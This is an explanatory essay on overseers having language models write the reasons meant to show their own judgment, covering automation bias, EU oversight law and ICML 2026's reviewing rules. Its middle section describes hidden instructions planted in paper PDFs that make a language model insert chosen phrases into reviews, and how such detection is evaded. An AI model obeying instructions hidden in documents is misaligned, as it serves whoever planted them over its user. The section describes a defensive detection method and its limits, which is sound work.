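# When people use AI to write the justifications meant to show their own independent judgment

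## Why a person is asked to give reasons, and what changes when a model writes them

Institutions that make consequential decisions often require a named person to write down the reasons. A conference reviewer explains a score, a caseworker explains a refusal, and a doctor signs a note that contains a rationale. Many of these rules now apply to people who check a computer's output as well as to people who decide unaided. Either way, institutions treat the written reasons as proof that a person has judged the case. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, that person has been able to have a language model (an AI system that writes text in response to instructions) produce the reasons in seconds.

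In software development, for example, coding agents (language models that write and run programs with little supervision) often ask a developer to approve a command before running it. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, observes that the developer often cannot realistically work out the consequences in the time available, and that some requests now include a summarized justification. Suppose the developer's employer also wants a log entry explaining why each command was safe. The developer pastes in the agent's summary and clicks "approve". The log now contains a reason, a name and a time for a command that no person has examined.

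The employer's rule is a justification requirement because it makes the overseer, the person whose judgment is supposed to act as a check, record reasons. The developer pasted a delegated justification, meaning that a model wrote the reasons the overseer was supposed to give. Whether this matters depends on what the employer wanted the log for.

### Four jobs of a written justification

Having to write a paragraph of reasons normally makes the overseer think. The paragraph is also evidence that they did, gives the person affected something to contest, and ties a named individual to the outcome. When a model writes it, the paragraph can serve some of these purposes without serving the others.

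Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify oneself to others accountability, and they have studied how it affects thinking. Wilkins (2019) reviews this research in a master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*. In Philip Tetlock's experiments of the 1980s, people who expected to justify their judgments gave less weight to the information they met first. They were also slower to blame someone's character for what the situation had caused. Those who expected to face an opponent either shifted their view or thought about it in a more complex way. Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, as Wilkins reports it, found the largest benefits when people knew before deciding that they would have to justify the decision, and did not know the audience.

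The effect is not reliable, though. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) state their finding in their title: *Justifying the judgment process affects confidence but neither accuracy, nor strategy use*. Any benefit comes from expecting to have to produce the reasons. An overseer who knows from the start that a model will produce them doesn't expect this, so the benefit is probably the first of the requirement's functions to be lost. Some overseers will think hard anyway, but not because of the requirement.

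A page of reasons that fit one particular case used to be evidence that its author had read the case, because it was hard to write otherwise. With a model, someone who hasn't read the case can easily produce one. This also hurts overseers who never use a model, since a reader can no longer tell their careful page from a generated one by its fluency or grasp of detail. Length was always a poor guide to how carefully someone had thought, since, as Lumbroso points out, a one-word approval can follow real deliberation if the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it.

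Giving reasons lets the person affected by a decision, such as a refused applicant, dispute the grounds for it. Lumbroso uses a study of felony sentencing in Virginia to describe what happens when grounds are not recorded. Judges there departed from identical risk scores in racially patterned ways. No rule required them to record their reasons in a way that an outsider could assess, and the pattern was discovered only when economists later analyzed the sentences in bulk.

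Model-written reasons can still do this job, but only if the decision really rests on them. If the model composed them afterwards, the applicant may refute every one without changing the decision, because it rests on something else. As a practical test, Lumbroso proposes that a recorded reason should state what condition would have reversed the choice. A coding agent that reports only that it kept the newer of two versions of a file has given a bare assertion. If it adds that the older version still referred to a component that no longer exists, anyone can open the file and check. A model can also invent such a condition, but a check can show that it is false.

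When a model writes the reasons, responsibility is the function least affected, because a signature binds the signer whoever typed the text. In some settings, the signer bears too much responsibility. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, borrows Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame when a technical system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. That describes a caseworker with ninety seconds per file better than it describes someone who had the time and authority but chose to paste in a model's text.

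A person who signs a form may also feel less responsible for it than they are. Cummings argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that decision aids can weaken the user's sense of responsibility.

### Degrees of delegation

"The model wrote it" can describe very different uses of a model. In the mildest, an overseer reads the case, decides, writes the reasons and has a model correct the English. The decision and the reasons are still the overseer's own, and the correction helps people working in a second language considerably. The only drawback is that a suspicious reader may think a model wrote the text.

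Expanding notes goes further. When a reviewer types "sample too small, no control group" and gets back three paragraphs, the verdict and its main grounds are the reviewer's, but the model has to fill the remaining space and may do so with objections the reviewer never had. The reviewer loses little by deleting them, but leaving them in means signing arguments that nobody holds, which the paper's author will then spend time answering.

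An overseer may also decide first and then ask a model for reasons to match. The decision is the overseer's own and may well be right, but the model has to reconstruct the reasons, so they reflect the overseer's actual thinking only as far as the model can guess it.

People have long drafted reasons for their superiors. Law clerks write opinions for judges and junior officials write letters for ministers, and few regard this as fraud. But a clerk has read the file and can object. American judges say an opinion "won't write" when trying to set down the reasons exposes a fault in the result. A model will usually produce a fluent justification for either granting or refusing a request on the same file, so the drafting no longer tests the decision.

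In the most extreme case, the overseer gives the model the case file and asks for the verdict and the reasons together. The overseer then only signs off on the result and takes responsibility for it.

One person can move along this scale within an afternoon. Even a summary requested before reading determines which facts the overseer will weigh. Rule-makers have to draw a line somewhere on the scale, as the organizers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, did for reviewers in 2026. Where people stand on it may also affect how well they check AI output later. Spatola, in Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* (2026), reports that people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers than on ones that supported their own deliberation. When a system that gave direct answers later provided wrong guidance, they were worse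 at spotting even obvious errors.

### The closed loop

Which model writes the justification is a separate question from how much of it the model writes. A grant officer who uses ChatGPT to explain a decision about a museum is using an outside tool. But if a radiologist has a diagnostic system draft the note confirming that system's own finding, this creates a closed loop, in which the AI system under review also writes the reasons for approving its output.

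An unrelated model may catch an error the first one made, but this isn't guaranteed, because different models learn from much the same text and share many mistakes. The error is less likely to be caught in the closed loop. If a system misread a date on the first pass, it may well misread it again or accept its earlier output without rechecking it.

A human reviewer gets little help from reading what the model has written. Lumbroso separates language that informs a reader from language that gets a reader to act, and describes the failure as "explanation-shaped output calibrated for approval rather than truth". Experimental work that Lumbroso cites supports this. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kim and colleagues found the same with language models in 2025, and also found that it helped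 when the reader could check a source or notice an inconsistency.

An invented example shows how the loop affects the record. A model makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong. In one office, a reviewer reads the cases and catches 70 of the errors. In another, the reviewer has the same model write the approvals, and the model catches 10. Neither office overturns a correct decision.

| Invented figures | Reviewer reads the cases | Same model writes the approvals |
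|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 70 | 10 |
| Errors passed | 30 | 90 |
| Decisions approved | 930 | 990 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 3.2% | 9.1% |
| Decisions with reasons on file | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Without review, 10% of the decisions would be wrong, so the second office's review, with its thousand written reasons, lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point. An inspector who checks that every file contains reasons will pass both offices.

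The number of times each office overruled the model, 70 against 10, doesn't by itself show an inspector which office reviewed more carefully. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors would also overrule only 10 decisions if the model had made about 14 mistakes instead of 100, and the inspector doesn't know how many it made. To find out, someone has to decide a sample of the approved cases again from scratch. In a sample of 200 approvals from each office, this would reveal about 6 errors in the first and about 18 in the second.

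The result of this example depends entirely on the catch rates. A human reviewer who reads every case may catch fewer than 70. A strong model, run separately and told to look for faults, might catch more, and an institution could reasonably choose to use one. It should then know that it is relying on an automated check.

### Automation bias, and whether accountability reduces it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it against other evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, include cases where the contradictory information is right in front of the user. Researchers distinguish omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, from commission errors, in which they follow the machine's recommendation despite better evidence against it.

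*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the instruments were always accurate but the aid could be wrong.

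The aid did not report six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Nearly a quarter followed it all six times, and one student never did.

The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%, so blind faith does not explain their behavior very well. The aid also improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An organization that tracked only total performance would have been pleased with the aid and missed the new kind of error.

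*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of it and follow the machine anyway. The article associates the weak form with negligence. Letting a model write the justification seems likely to encourage both forms, since an overseer who does not have to write it has less reason to open the file, and one who has noticed a problem can let the model explain it away.

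People who follow machines too readily might do so less if they had to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 and found that students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017), Shah and Bliss had 52 students pick out targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more identification errors, but not among the students the researchers held accountable.

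In 2019, Wilkins found only these two experiments on the subject and added a third, in which 40 people played a resource-sharing game with an automated partner. Half of them expected an interview afterwards. The two groups differed on three of eleven measures, but not on how prepared people felt to justify their choices. This is weak evidence because the experiment had so many measures and so few players.

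Wilkins's count leaves out a less encouraging study. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights with the same kinds of trap, and imposing accountability on them made no significant difference. In a later analysis of the data, pilots who reported feeling accountable of their own accord had double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Perhaps the imposed accountability added nothing because professional pilots already feel as accountable as an experimenter can make them. Careful people may also be more likely both to double-check and to describe themselves as accountable, in which case feeling accountable results from being careful rather than causing it.

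These results give modest support to the idea that having to answer for a decision makes people check the machine. They come from small groups, mostly students, working with aids that issued prompts, and no participant could have the aid do the explaining. The experiments therefore measure the effect of accountability when people must explain their decisions themselves. A written justification may not hold anyone accountable in this way if a model can write it, though an interview is harder to delegate.

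More recent work gives reasons to expect the bias to grow. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face a stream of requests from an AI agent stop attending to what they approve. It also collects findings that users take a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer is accurate. It is a position paper, but the mechanism is plain enough, because a well-written justification looks like what the overseer was supposed to be checking for.

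### What European law requires, and Green's objection

Two EU provisions are the usual reference points for human oversight. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorize. Under the first two, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

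Much depends on how the word "solely" is interpreted. European regulators advise that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the person involved needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The European Union briefing lists, among other flawed assumptions, the belief that a decision stops being automated once a human supervises the system. On that view, a decision may still be solely automated when a caseworker signs whatever a model decided and explained.

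Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Mitchell and colleagues summarize this as the ability to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, stay alert to automation bias, and intervene in, override or disregard what the system produces. Article 14 does not require the overseer to write reasons, let alone to write them unaided; duties to give reasons come from other law.

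Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amending regulation that postponed it. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas confirms in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14.

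Whether rules of this kind work at all is disputed. In 2022, Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and argued that they have two flaws. First, people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. They follow an algorithm's bad advice, override its good advice, and bring in their own biases. Second, because the policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, they make faulty systems look safe. An agency can adopt a questionable algorithm, cite human oversight as a safeguard, and blame the person overseeing it when something goes wrong.

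Green wrote before ChatGPT, about officials who were still supposed to do the reading themselves. Having a model write the justification makes the second flaw worse, because an agency can now point to a full set of written reasons in addition to a human overseer. Gaube and colleagues are less pessimistic. They cite Green for the point that oversight may sometimes be beyond human ability, but they think it can work where institutions assign it deliberately and give the overseer time, training and real power to intervene. They would judge it by whether harms become rarer and less severe.

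Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve both the justification and the evidence. An agency that relies on written reasons might get this evidence by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the overseers catch.

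## The 2026 ICML conference: a ban, a hidden test and a randomized trial

Peer review requires researchers to justify their judgments to one another. At the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reviewers score each paper from 1 to 6 and must explain the score. On the review form, they summarize the paper as they understand it, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and give a final justification after the authors reply. Area chairs, senior researchers who each oversee a batch of papers, use these reviews to recommend which papers to accept.

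In 2025, ICML banned reviewers from using language models. The 2026 conference, held in Seoul in July, received 24,661 papers, up from 6,538 in 2023, and had 17,886 reviewers. For that conference, ICML introduced two rules, one strict and one permissive. It hid a test in the papers to catch reviewers who broke the strict rule, and ran a randomized trial to compare the two rules. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report the trial and a survey of the reviewers in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. Several of them also organized the conference, so they were partly evaluating their own policy.

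### Where the two rules drew the line

The strict rule banned language models at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. The permissive rule let reviewers give the paper to a model and use it to explain difficult passages, look for related work and polish a review they had already written. They could not ask it for a summary of the paper, the paper's strengths or weaknesses, points or questions to raise, an outline, or the review itself. Because submissions are confidential, they also had to use a service that did not train on what they entered.

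ICML illustrated the permissive rule with a sample routine. The reviewer reads the paper and asks the model about anything unclear, then stops using the model and writes down the summary, the strengths and weaknesses, the verdict and three main reasons for it. After that, the reviewer goes back to the model to polish the wording. A reviewer who works this way has settled the judgment and the reasons before the model edits the text. The rule did not mention having a model expand a reviewer's notes into paragraphs, which would delegate more of the writing.

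The organizers wrote two rules because their reviewers disagreed. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes two small surveys of past reviewers. In one, with 74 respondents, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive rule. About 70% of respondents expected to use a model for polishing, and about 40% said that going without its help in writing would hamper them. The organizers knew that allowing polishing would make the permissive rule harder to enforce, because a text detector relies only on wording and can't prove a violation if reviewers are allowed to run their text through a model.

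### How reviewers came under the ban, and what they stood to lose

Authors could insist on reviewers who were under the ban, and they did so for 7,041 of the 23,918 papers in the main track (29.4%). Of the 16,824 reviewers who stated a preference, 16.2% wanted the ban, 33.9% wanted the permissive rule and 49.9% would accept either. ICML then gave each reviewer one rule for all their papers, and about 63% ended up under the ban. The published policy allowed the organizers to impose the ban on people who preferred the permissive rule, but they did not. Everyone under the ban had asked for it or agreed to accept it, except for 486 late recruits, who had to follow it.

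Many reviewers had not volunteered, however. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, explains that authors had to nominate a qualified "reciprocal reviewer" for each paper, usually one of themselves. Anyone with four or more papers had to review or serve in another role. ICML aimed to give each reviewer five or six papers and allowed no reduced loads.

Conferences don't pay their reviewers and usually have little leverage over those who review badly. Reciprocal reviewing gives them some, because the reviewers have also submitted papers. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the organizers may reject every paper by an author who neglects reviewing duties, and breaking the rule on language models counts as neglect. This also penalizes co-authors, who may know nothing about the review.

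The organizers printed a reminder of the assigned rule on the first page of every paper. On the review form, they also required reviewers to sign a statement that they had followed their rule and understood that breaking it could get their own papers rejected. A reviewer who pasted in a model's text under the ban therefore broke a promise and then signed a false statement.

### How the hidden-phrase test worked

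Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe the test in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then hid an instruction in the paper's PDF telling a language model to include both phrases in any review. A person looking at the page would not normally see it. If a reviewer uploaded the PDF to a language model and pasted in the review it wrote, that review usually contained both phrases.

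The organizers then used software to search each review for the two phrases they had drawn for that paper. Someone checked every match by hand, because an honest reviewer might have noticed the instruction and quoted it to report it.

Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) proposed the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* because they wanted to avoid accusing people for how they write. If the organizers had searched for expressions that models overuse, a reviewer who happened to like those expressions would come under suspicion every year. Drawing phrases at random avoids this because the draw has no connection with a reviewer's style, and someone who writes a review without a model has no way of knowing which phrases the organizers drew.

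If the organizers draw one phrase at random from a list of *W*, a human-written review that happens to contain *k* of the listed phrases has a *k*/*W* chance of a false match. Across many reviews, the chance of at least one false match, called the family-wise error rate, is at most the sum of these fractions.

ICML drew each pair of phrases from a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, which contains about 14.4 billion possible pairs. Suppose each of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban happened to contain eight of the phrases, which make 28 pairs. The chance of even one false match among all the reviews would be at most 53,000 × 28 ÷ 14.4 billion, or about 1 in 10,000. The figure of eight is invented, but Agarwal and colleagues calculated the same family-wise error rate for the real reviews.

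Using a single phrase from a short list would have carried a much higher risk of false accusations. Rao and colleagues tested this with a list of 1,000 rare technical terms and 28,028 reviews from another machine-learning conference, ICLR 2024, in which they had planted nothing. The average review contained 4.7 of the terms, and the term they drew at random appeared in about 0.4% of reviews, which would have meant more than 100 false accusations. A statistical correction removed the false matches but also made the test miss nearly all of the model-written reviews they had mixed in. Invented citations worked far better. Combining one of 9,999 surnames with one of 11 years gave about 110,000 possibilities, and the test produced no false matches.

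These measures protect honest reviewers but don't ensure that the test catches dishonest ones. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. A reviewer could find the instruction and delete it, or reword the model's text. News of the test was public for almost the whole review period. The test also could not detect reviewers who asked a model for a paper's weaknesses and then wrote them up themselves. Agarwal and colleagues say the test may have caught only the most careless users.

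Rao and colleagues found that two ways of evading detection often fail. When they had a second model paraphrase the review, the invented citation survived at least 94% of the time, although a prescribed opening sentence never did. When they asked a model whether a paper contained hidden instructions of this kind, it detected them in at most 19% of cases.

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, hid instructions in submitted papers later in 2026, and some researchers object to the method on principle. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer says it treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Auer had converted a paper to a Word document, which made the instruction visible, and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors were trying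 to manipulate the review. The same instruction then turned up in a second paper. Other reviewers may have made this mistake without discovering it. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML test, reports overwhelming support for it from researchers who were tired of pasted-in reviews.

### 795 reviews and 497 rejected papers

The test flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. That is about 1.5% of the reviews and between 4% and 5% of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under the ban. The organizers deleted the flagged reviews. They removed 51 reviewers from the pool, along with everything they had written, because the test had flagged more than half of their reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, whose reciprocal reviewers had written flagged reviews.

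When Agarwal and colleagues first published these figures in March 2026, they described all 506 people as reciprocal reviewers. On 26 March they corrected the number of reciprocal reviewers to 398 and attributed the 497 papers to them. The other 108 people had broken the same rule and lost their reviews, but they did not receive the main penalty because they were not reciprocal reviewers for any active paper. Kim and colleagues also give the figure of 398.

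The organizers stressed that they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions, and they could hardly have done so from this evidence. Two matching phrases show that a model had the paper and contributed text to the review, but not whether the reviewer had also read the paper. A reviewer who studied it for a day and had a model write up the notes would be flagged just as easily as one who never opened it. Both would have broken the total ban, so the organizers did not need to distinguish between them.

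The same test flagged about 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews written under the permissive rule, and ICML took no action. A match did not prove wrongdoing, because these reviewers were allowed to upload a paper and have the model polish their review with the paper still in view.

### The randomized trial

The organizers randomized papers and reviewers separately. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors had allowed the permissive rule, they moved a random tenth (1,686) to the ban, and only reviewers under the ban could review these. The remaining 15,191 could have a mix of reviewers under the ban and reviewers under the permissive rule, which weakens the contrast between the two groups of papers.

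| Average result for papers | Ban | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of review in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' quality rating (standardized) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Only the last two rows show differences that chance can't easily explain. Reviews under the permissive rule were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. Length may account for part of the higher rating, since the gap in quality fell from 0.08 to 0.04 when Kim and colleagues adjusted for it. They cite an earlier NeurIPS experiment in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information.

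For the second comparison, the organizers took reviewers who would accept either rule and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one. They put 1,008 of them under the ban and 912 under the permissive rule. The researchers could compare reviews directly on the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group. Scores differed by an average of 0.002 points and confidence by 0.004. The permissive group again wrote more, by 199 characters, but this time area chairs rated the two groups' reviews about equally.

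### What reviewers admitted

In July 2026, about two months after ICML announced its decisions, the researchers sent an anonymous survey to reviewers and area chairs. They received 1,486 usable responses, 1,311 of them from reviewers. Of the 732 who said they had been under the ban, 165 (22.5%) reported using a language model anyway. Of the 425 under the permissive rule, 91.5% had used one, and 155 (36.5%) reported at least one use the rule explicitly forbade.

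The uses that the permissive rule forbade were mostly parts of the judgment itself. About 24% of these reviewers had brainstormed feedback or questions with a model, 16% had it draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% had it identify strengths or weaknesses. The rule did not clearly cover some other common uses. About 41% had a model check the paper's technical correctness, and 23% had it expand notes or bullet points into full text. Checking a proof for mistakes is hard to distinguish from looking for weaknesses, so some of these reviewers may have broken the rule without realizing it.

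The survey asked reviewers whether any of their AI use had been inappropriate. Those who said some of it might have been inappropriate often blamed their workload, a lack of time or uncertainty about what was acceptable. Some described giving up part of the judgment as well as the writing. One did not feel the review was completely their own, and another said a model had sometimes influenced them to change their final judgment.

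Most users were more comfortable. About 84% said they had checked the model's output very or extremely carefully, 83% stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews, and 76% thought the model had improved review quality. These are self-assessments, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which reviewers' confidence did not correlate with the measured quality of their reviews. About 69% noticed no change in how far the review felt like their own, 20% felt more ownership and only 11% felt less. People can evidently have a model write part of their reasons and still feel that the review is their own.

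The ban did influence behavior. Among reviewers who had not used a model and explained why, 62% cited the policy. Others did not trust a model's criticism, wanted to form their own view, or thought they owed it to the authors to read the papers themselves.

### Three estimates of how many broke the ban

Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial text detector. It classed only 52.2% of the reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, and the rest as AI-generated or mixed. This is the third measure of rule-breaking under the ban, and the three differ widely.

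| Measure | What it counts | Result under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden phrases | Reviews containing both planted phrases | 1.5% of reviews |
| Survey | Reviewers who report any use of a model | 22.5% of reviewers |
| Text detector | Reviews not classed as human-written | 47.8% of reviews |

The first two figures differ partly because one is a share of reviews and the other a share of people. The hidden phrases caught 4% to 5% of reviewers. The survey also left out everyone the test had caught, but adding them back would raise its figure only from 22.5% to about 26%. If the survey is right about everybody else, the test caught roughly one rule-breaker in six. This is not surprising, because someone who used a model only to understand a difficult theorem had still broken the ban, but the planted phrases would never have appeared in their review.

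Only about 7% of the people who could have answered the survey did so, and 41% of the reviewers who responded had won ICML's top award for reviewing, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Weighting the answers to correct for this overrepresentation barely changed the result (23.3%), but it can't correct for other differences between respondents and non-respondents. The true share is more likely to be above 22.5% than below it, because few people would falsely confess to breaking a rule, even anonymously, while some would conceal it.

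The detector's figure could be too low or too high. The detector misses reviewers who consulted a model and then wrote the review themselves, but it also labels some human writing as AI-generated and can flag text that a reviewer has only polished. The ban exempted ordinary grammar checkers, some of which now rewrite whole sentences, so a review could look partly machine-written without breaking the rule. The data don't show how much of the 47.8% comes from such cases.

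The detector is more useful for comparing the randomized groups. Among reviewers ICML randomly assigned to a rule, it classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive rule. Its mistakes on human writing should affect both groups about equally, so the 13-point gap probably reflects a real reduction in model-written text under the ban, though a good deal of it probably remained.

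The hidden phrases give anyone enforcing such a rule strong enough evidence to punish a named person, but they are a very poor guide to how common the practice is. The survey and the detector give a better idea of its scale, but punishing anyone based on them would be unfair.

### What the near-zero effects can show

The organizers randomized the rules on using language models, not the use itself, and many reviewers ignored their rule. The lack of effects therefore doesn't establish that using models makes no difference. Kim and colleagues reply that the detector results show the rules did change behavior, so disobedience can't fully explain the lack of effects. They are right, but how reassuring this is depends on how many reviewers changed their behavior.

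If using a model raises a reviewer's score by a fixed amount, the difference between the randomized groups will be that amount multiplied by the share of reviewers who used a model because of their rule. The trial's 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores ran from −0.067 to 0.071 points. According to the survey, model use was 22.5% under the ban and 91.5% under the permissive rule, a difference of 69 percentage points, so the effect on each additional user could be at most about 0.1 points on the six-point scale. According to the detector, the rule changed only 13% of reviews, so an effect as large as 0.55 points on each of those would still be consistent with the trial.

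The two calculations concern different kinds of use. The survey counted any use, including help with understanding a paper, while the detector responded only to the wording of the review. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that light assistance does not shift average scores, but much weaker evidence about reviews that a model wrote. Neither rule allowed model-written reviews, so the trial would not have compared them with human-written ones even if every reviewer had followed the rules.

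Average scores also would not reveal the most relevant kind of delegation. A reviewer who decides on a 3 and then has a model write the reasons will submit the same score as before. Equal acceptance rates also don't mean that the same papers were accepted. If models led reviewers to accept some weak papers and reject an equal number of strong ones, the averages would not change.

A measure of the quality of the reasons could detect this, and the trial's only such measure was the area chairs' ratings. The area chairs did not know which rule a reviewer was under, which is a strength. But they rated how good a review seemed, and models are good at producing text that seems thorough. ICML also reserved the lowest grade for reviews that were generic, dismissive or apparently written entirely by a model. An area chair could therefore mark a review down for reading like a model's work, whatever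 the merit of its arguments, or mark up a model-written review for its length if they didn't suspect a model had written it.

The area chairs were also under pressure. *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, a blog post, describes a hard-to-manage load of 16 papers, more than the blogger had overseen at any previous conference. Of the 160 area chairs who answered the survey, 75 had used a language model in their duties. ICML had given them no specific guidance on this. Among the 72 who described what they did, 46% had used a model to synthesize the reviewers' views and 6% to draft parts of their own recommendation. When an area chair uses a model to condense reviews that other people's models wrote, the reasons in those reviews can reach the final decision with little human reading.

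Kim and colleagues suggest that future trials measure a review's accuracy, its agreement with experts, or whether it leads authors to improve the paper. They cite an earlier experiment at a major machine-learning conference that tested accuracy with a planted error. Only one of 79 human reviews identified the error.

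## How much peer review AI writes, and what text detectors can show

ICML could test its reviewers because it controlled the papers they read. Anyone studying another conference or journal usually has only the finished reviews and must infer from their wording whether a model wrote them. Researchers have done this most often for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), because it publishes all its reviews, including those of rejected papers.

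### The 21% estimate for ICLR 2026

In November 2025, researchers began complaining that AI had written some of the reviews of their ICLR papers. One reported a review with 40 AI-generated questions. Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University had received unusually wordy feedback asking for non-standard statistical analyses, and he offered a reward to anyone who would scan the whole conference for AI-written text. According to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, which summarizes a report in Nature, the head of the detection company Pangram Labs replied the next day. Pangram then screened all 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews.

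*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the company's detector, EditLens, classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. EditLens classes text as fully human, fully AI-generated, or one of three grades of AI editing in between. To check for false alarms, Pangram ran it on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT. It classed none of these as fully AI-generated and about 1 in 1,000 as lightly AI-edited.

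This check tests only whether EditLens mistakes purely human writing for a model's. Almost no reviewers in 2022 had a language model polish their reviews, so the check can't show how EditLens treats reviews that were polished this way. ICLR's 2026 rules allowed such polishing if reviewers disclosed it. Having a model write the whole review could violate the conference's code of ethics, because the reviewer would be presenting an opinion that wasn't theirs as their own and might be breaching confidentiality.

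The day after Pangram published its analysis, ICLR announced in response that it would use detectors only to flag suspicious reviews for area chairs to check. Reviewers who had posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, could have their own papers rejected. The organizers asked authors who had received such reviews to send the evidence to the area chairs confidentially.

With this approach, the organizers don't have to prove who wrote a review, since an invented reference is an offense either way. It also protects reviewers whose style merely resembles a model's. But it can't catch someone who delegates the whole judgment to a model, submitting its fluent, accurate review of a paper they never opened, because the review contains no error for an area chair to find.

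### Measuring a whole conference without judging any single review

Pangram classified each review and counted the results, so any systematic error in the classification carries over into the total. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) instead estimated how much of a whole body of text came from a model, without classifying individual reviews.

They began with two collections. One contained ICLR reviews from before ChatGPT, and the other contained reviews that a model had written from papers and reviewing instructions. They counted how often each adjective appeared in each collection. Models favored certain adjectives heavily, and these became much more common in the ICLR 2024 reviews: "commendable" about 10 times as common as before, and "meticulous" about 35 times. Liang and colleagues then treated the new reviews as a mixture of the two kinds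 of text:

(1 − α)P + αQ

Here P is the distribution of words in human writing, Q is the distribution in the model's writing, and α is the share of the text that came from the model. A term's frequency in the new reviews should equal its frequency in human writing times the human share of the text, plus its frequency in the model's writing times the model's share.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an adjective appears in 0.1% of human sentences and 3.1% of model sentences. If it appears in 0.4% of the sentences in a new batch of reviews, the model's share is (0.4 − 0.1) ÷ (3.1 − 0.1), or 10%. An estimate from a single word would be unreliable, so the method uses all the adjectives together. It calculates the probability of each sentence *x* under P and under Q, then finds the share α that makes the observed text most likely by maximizing the sum of log[(1 − α)P(*x*) + αQ(*x*)] over all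 sentences.

When Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures with a known share of AI text, its estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points. The estimates barely changed when ChatGPT corrected typos and grammar. But when ChatGPT expanded a short outline into a full review, the method counted almost all of the review as AI text, even though a person had supplied the points in the outline.

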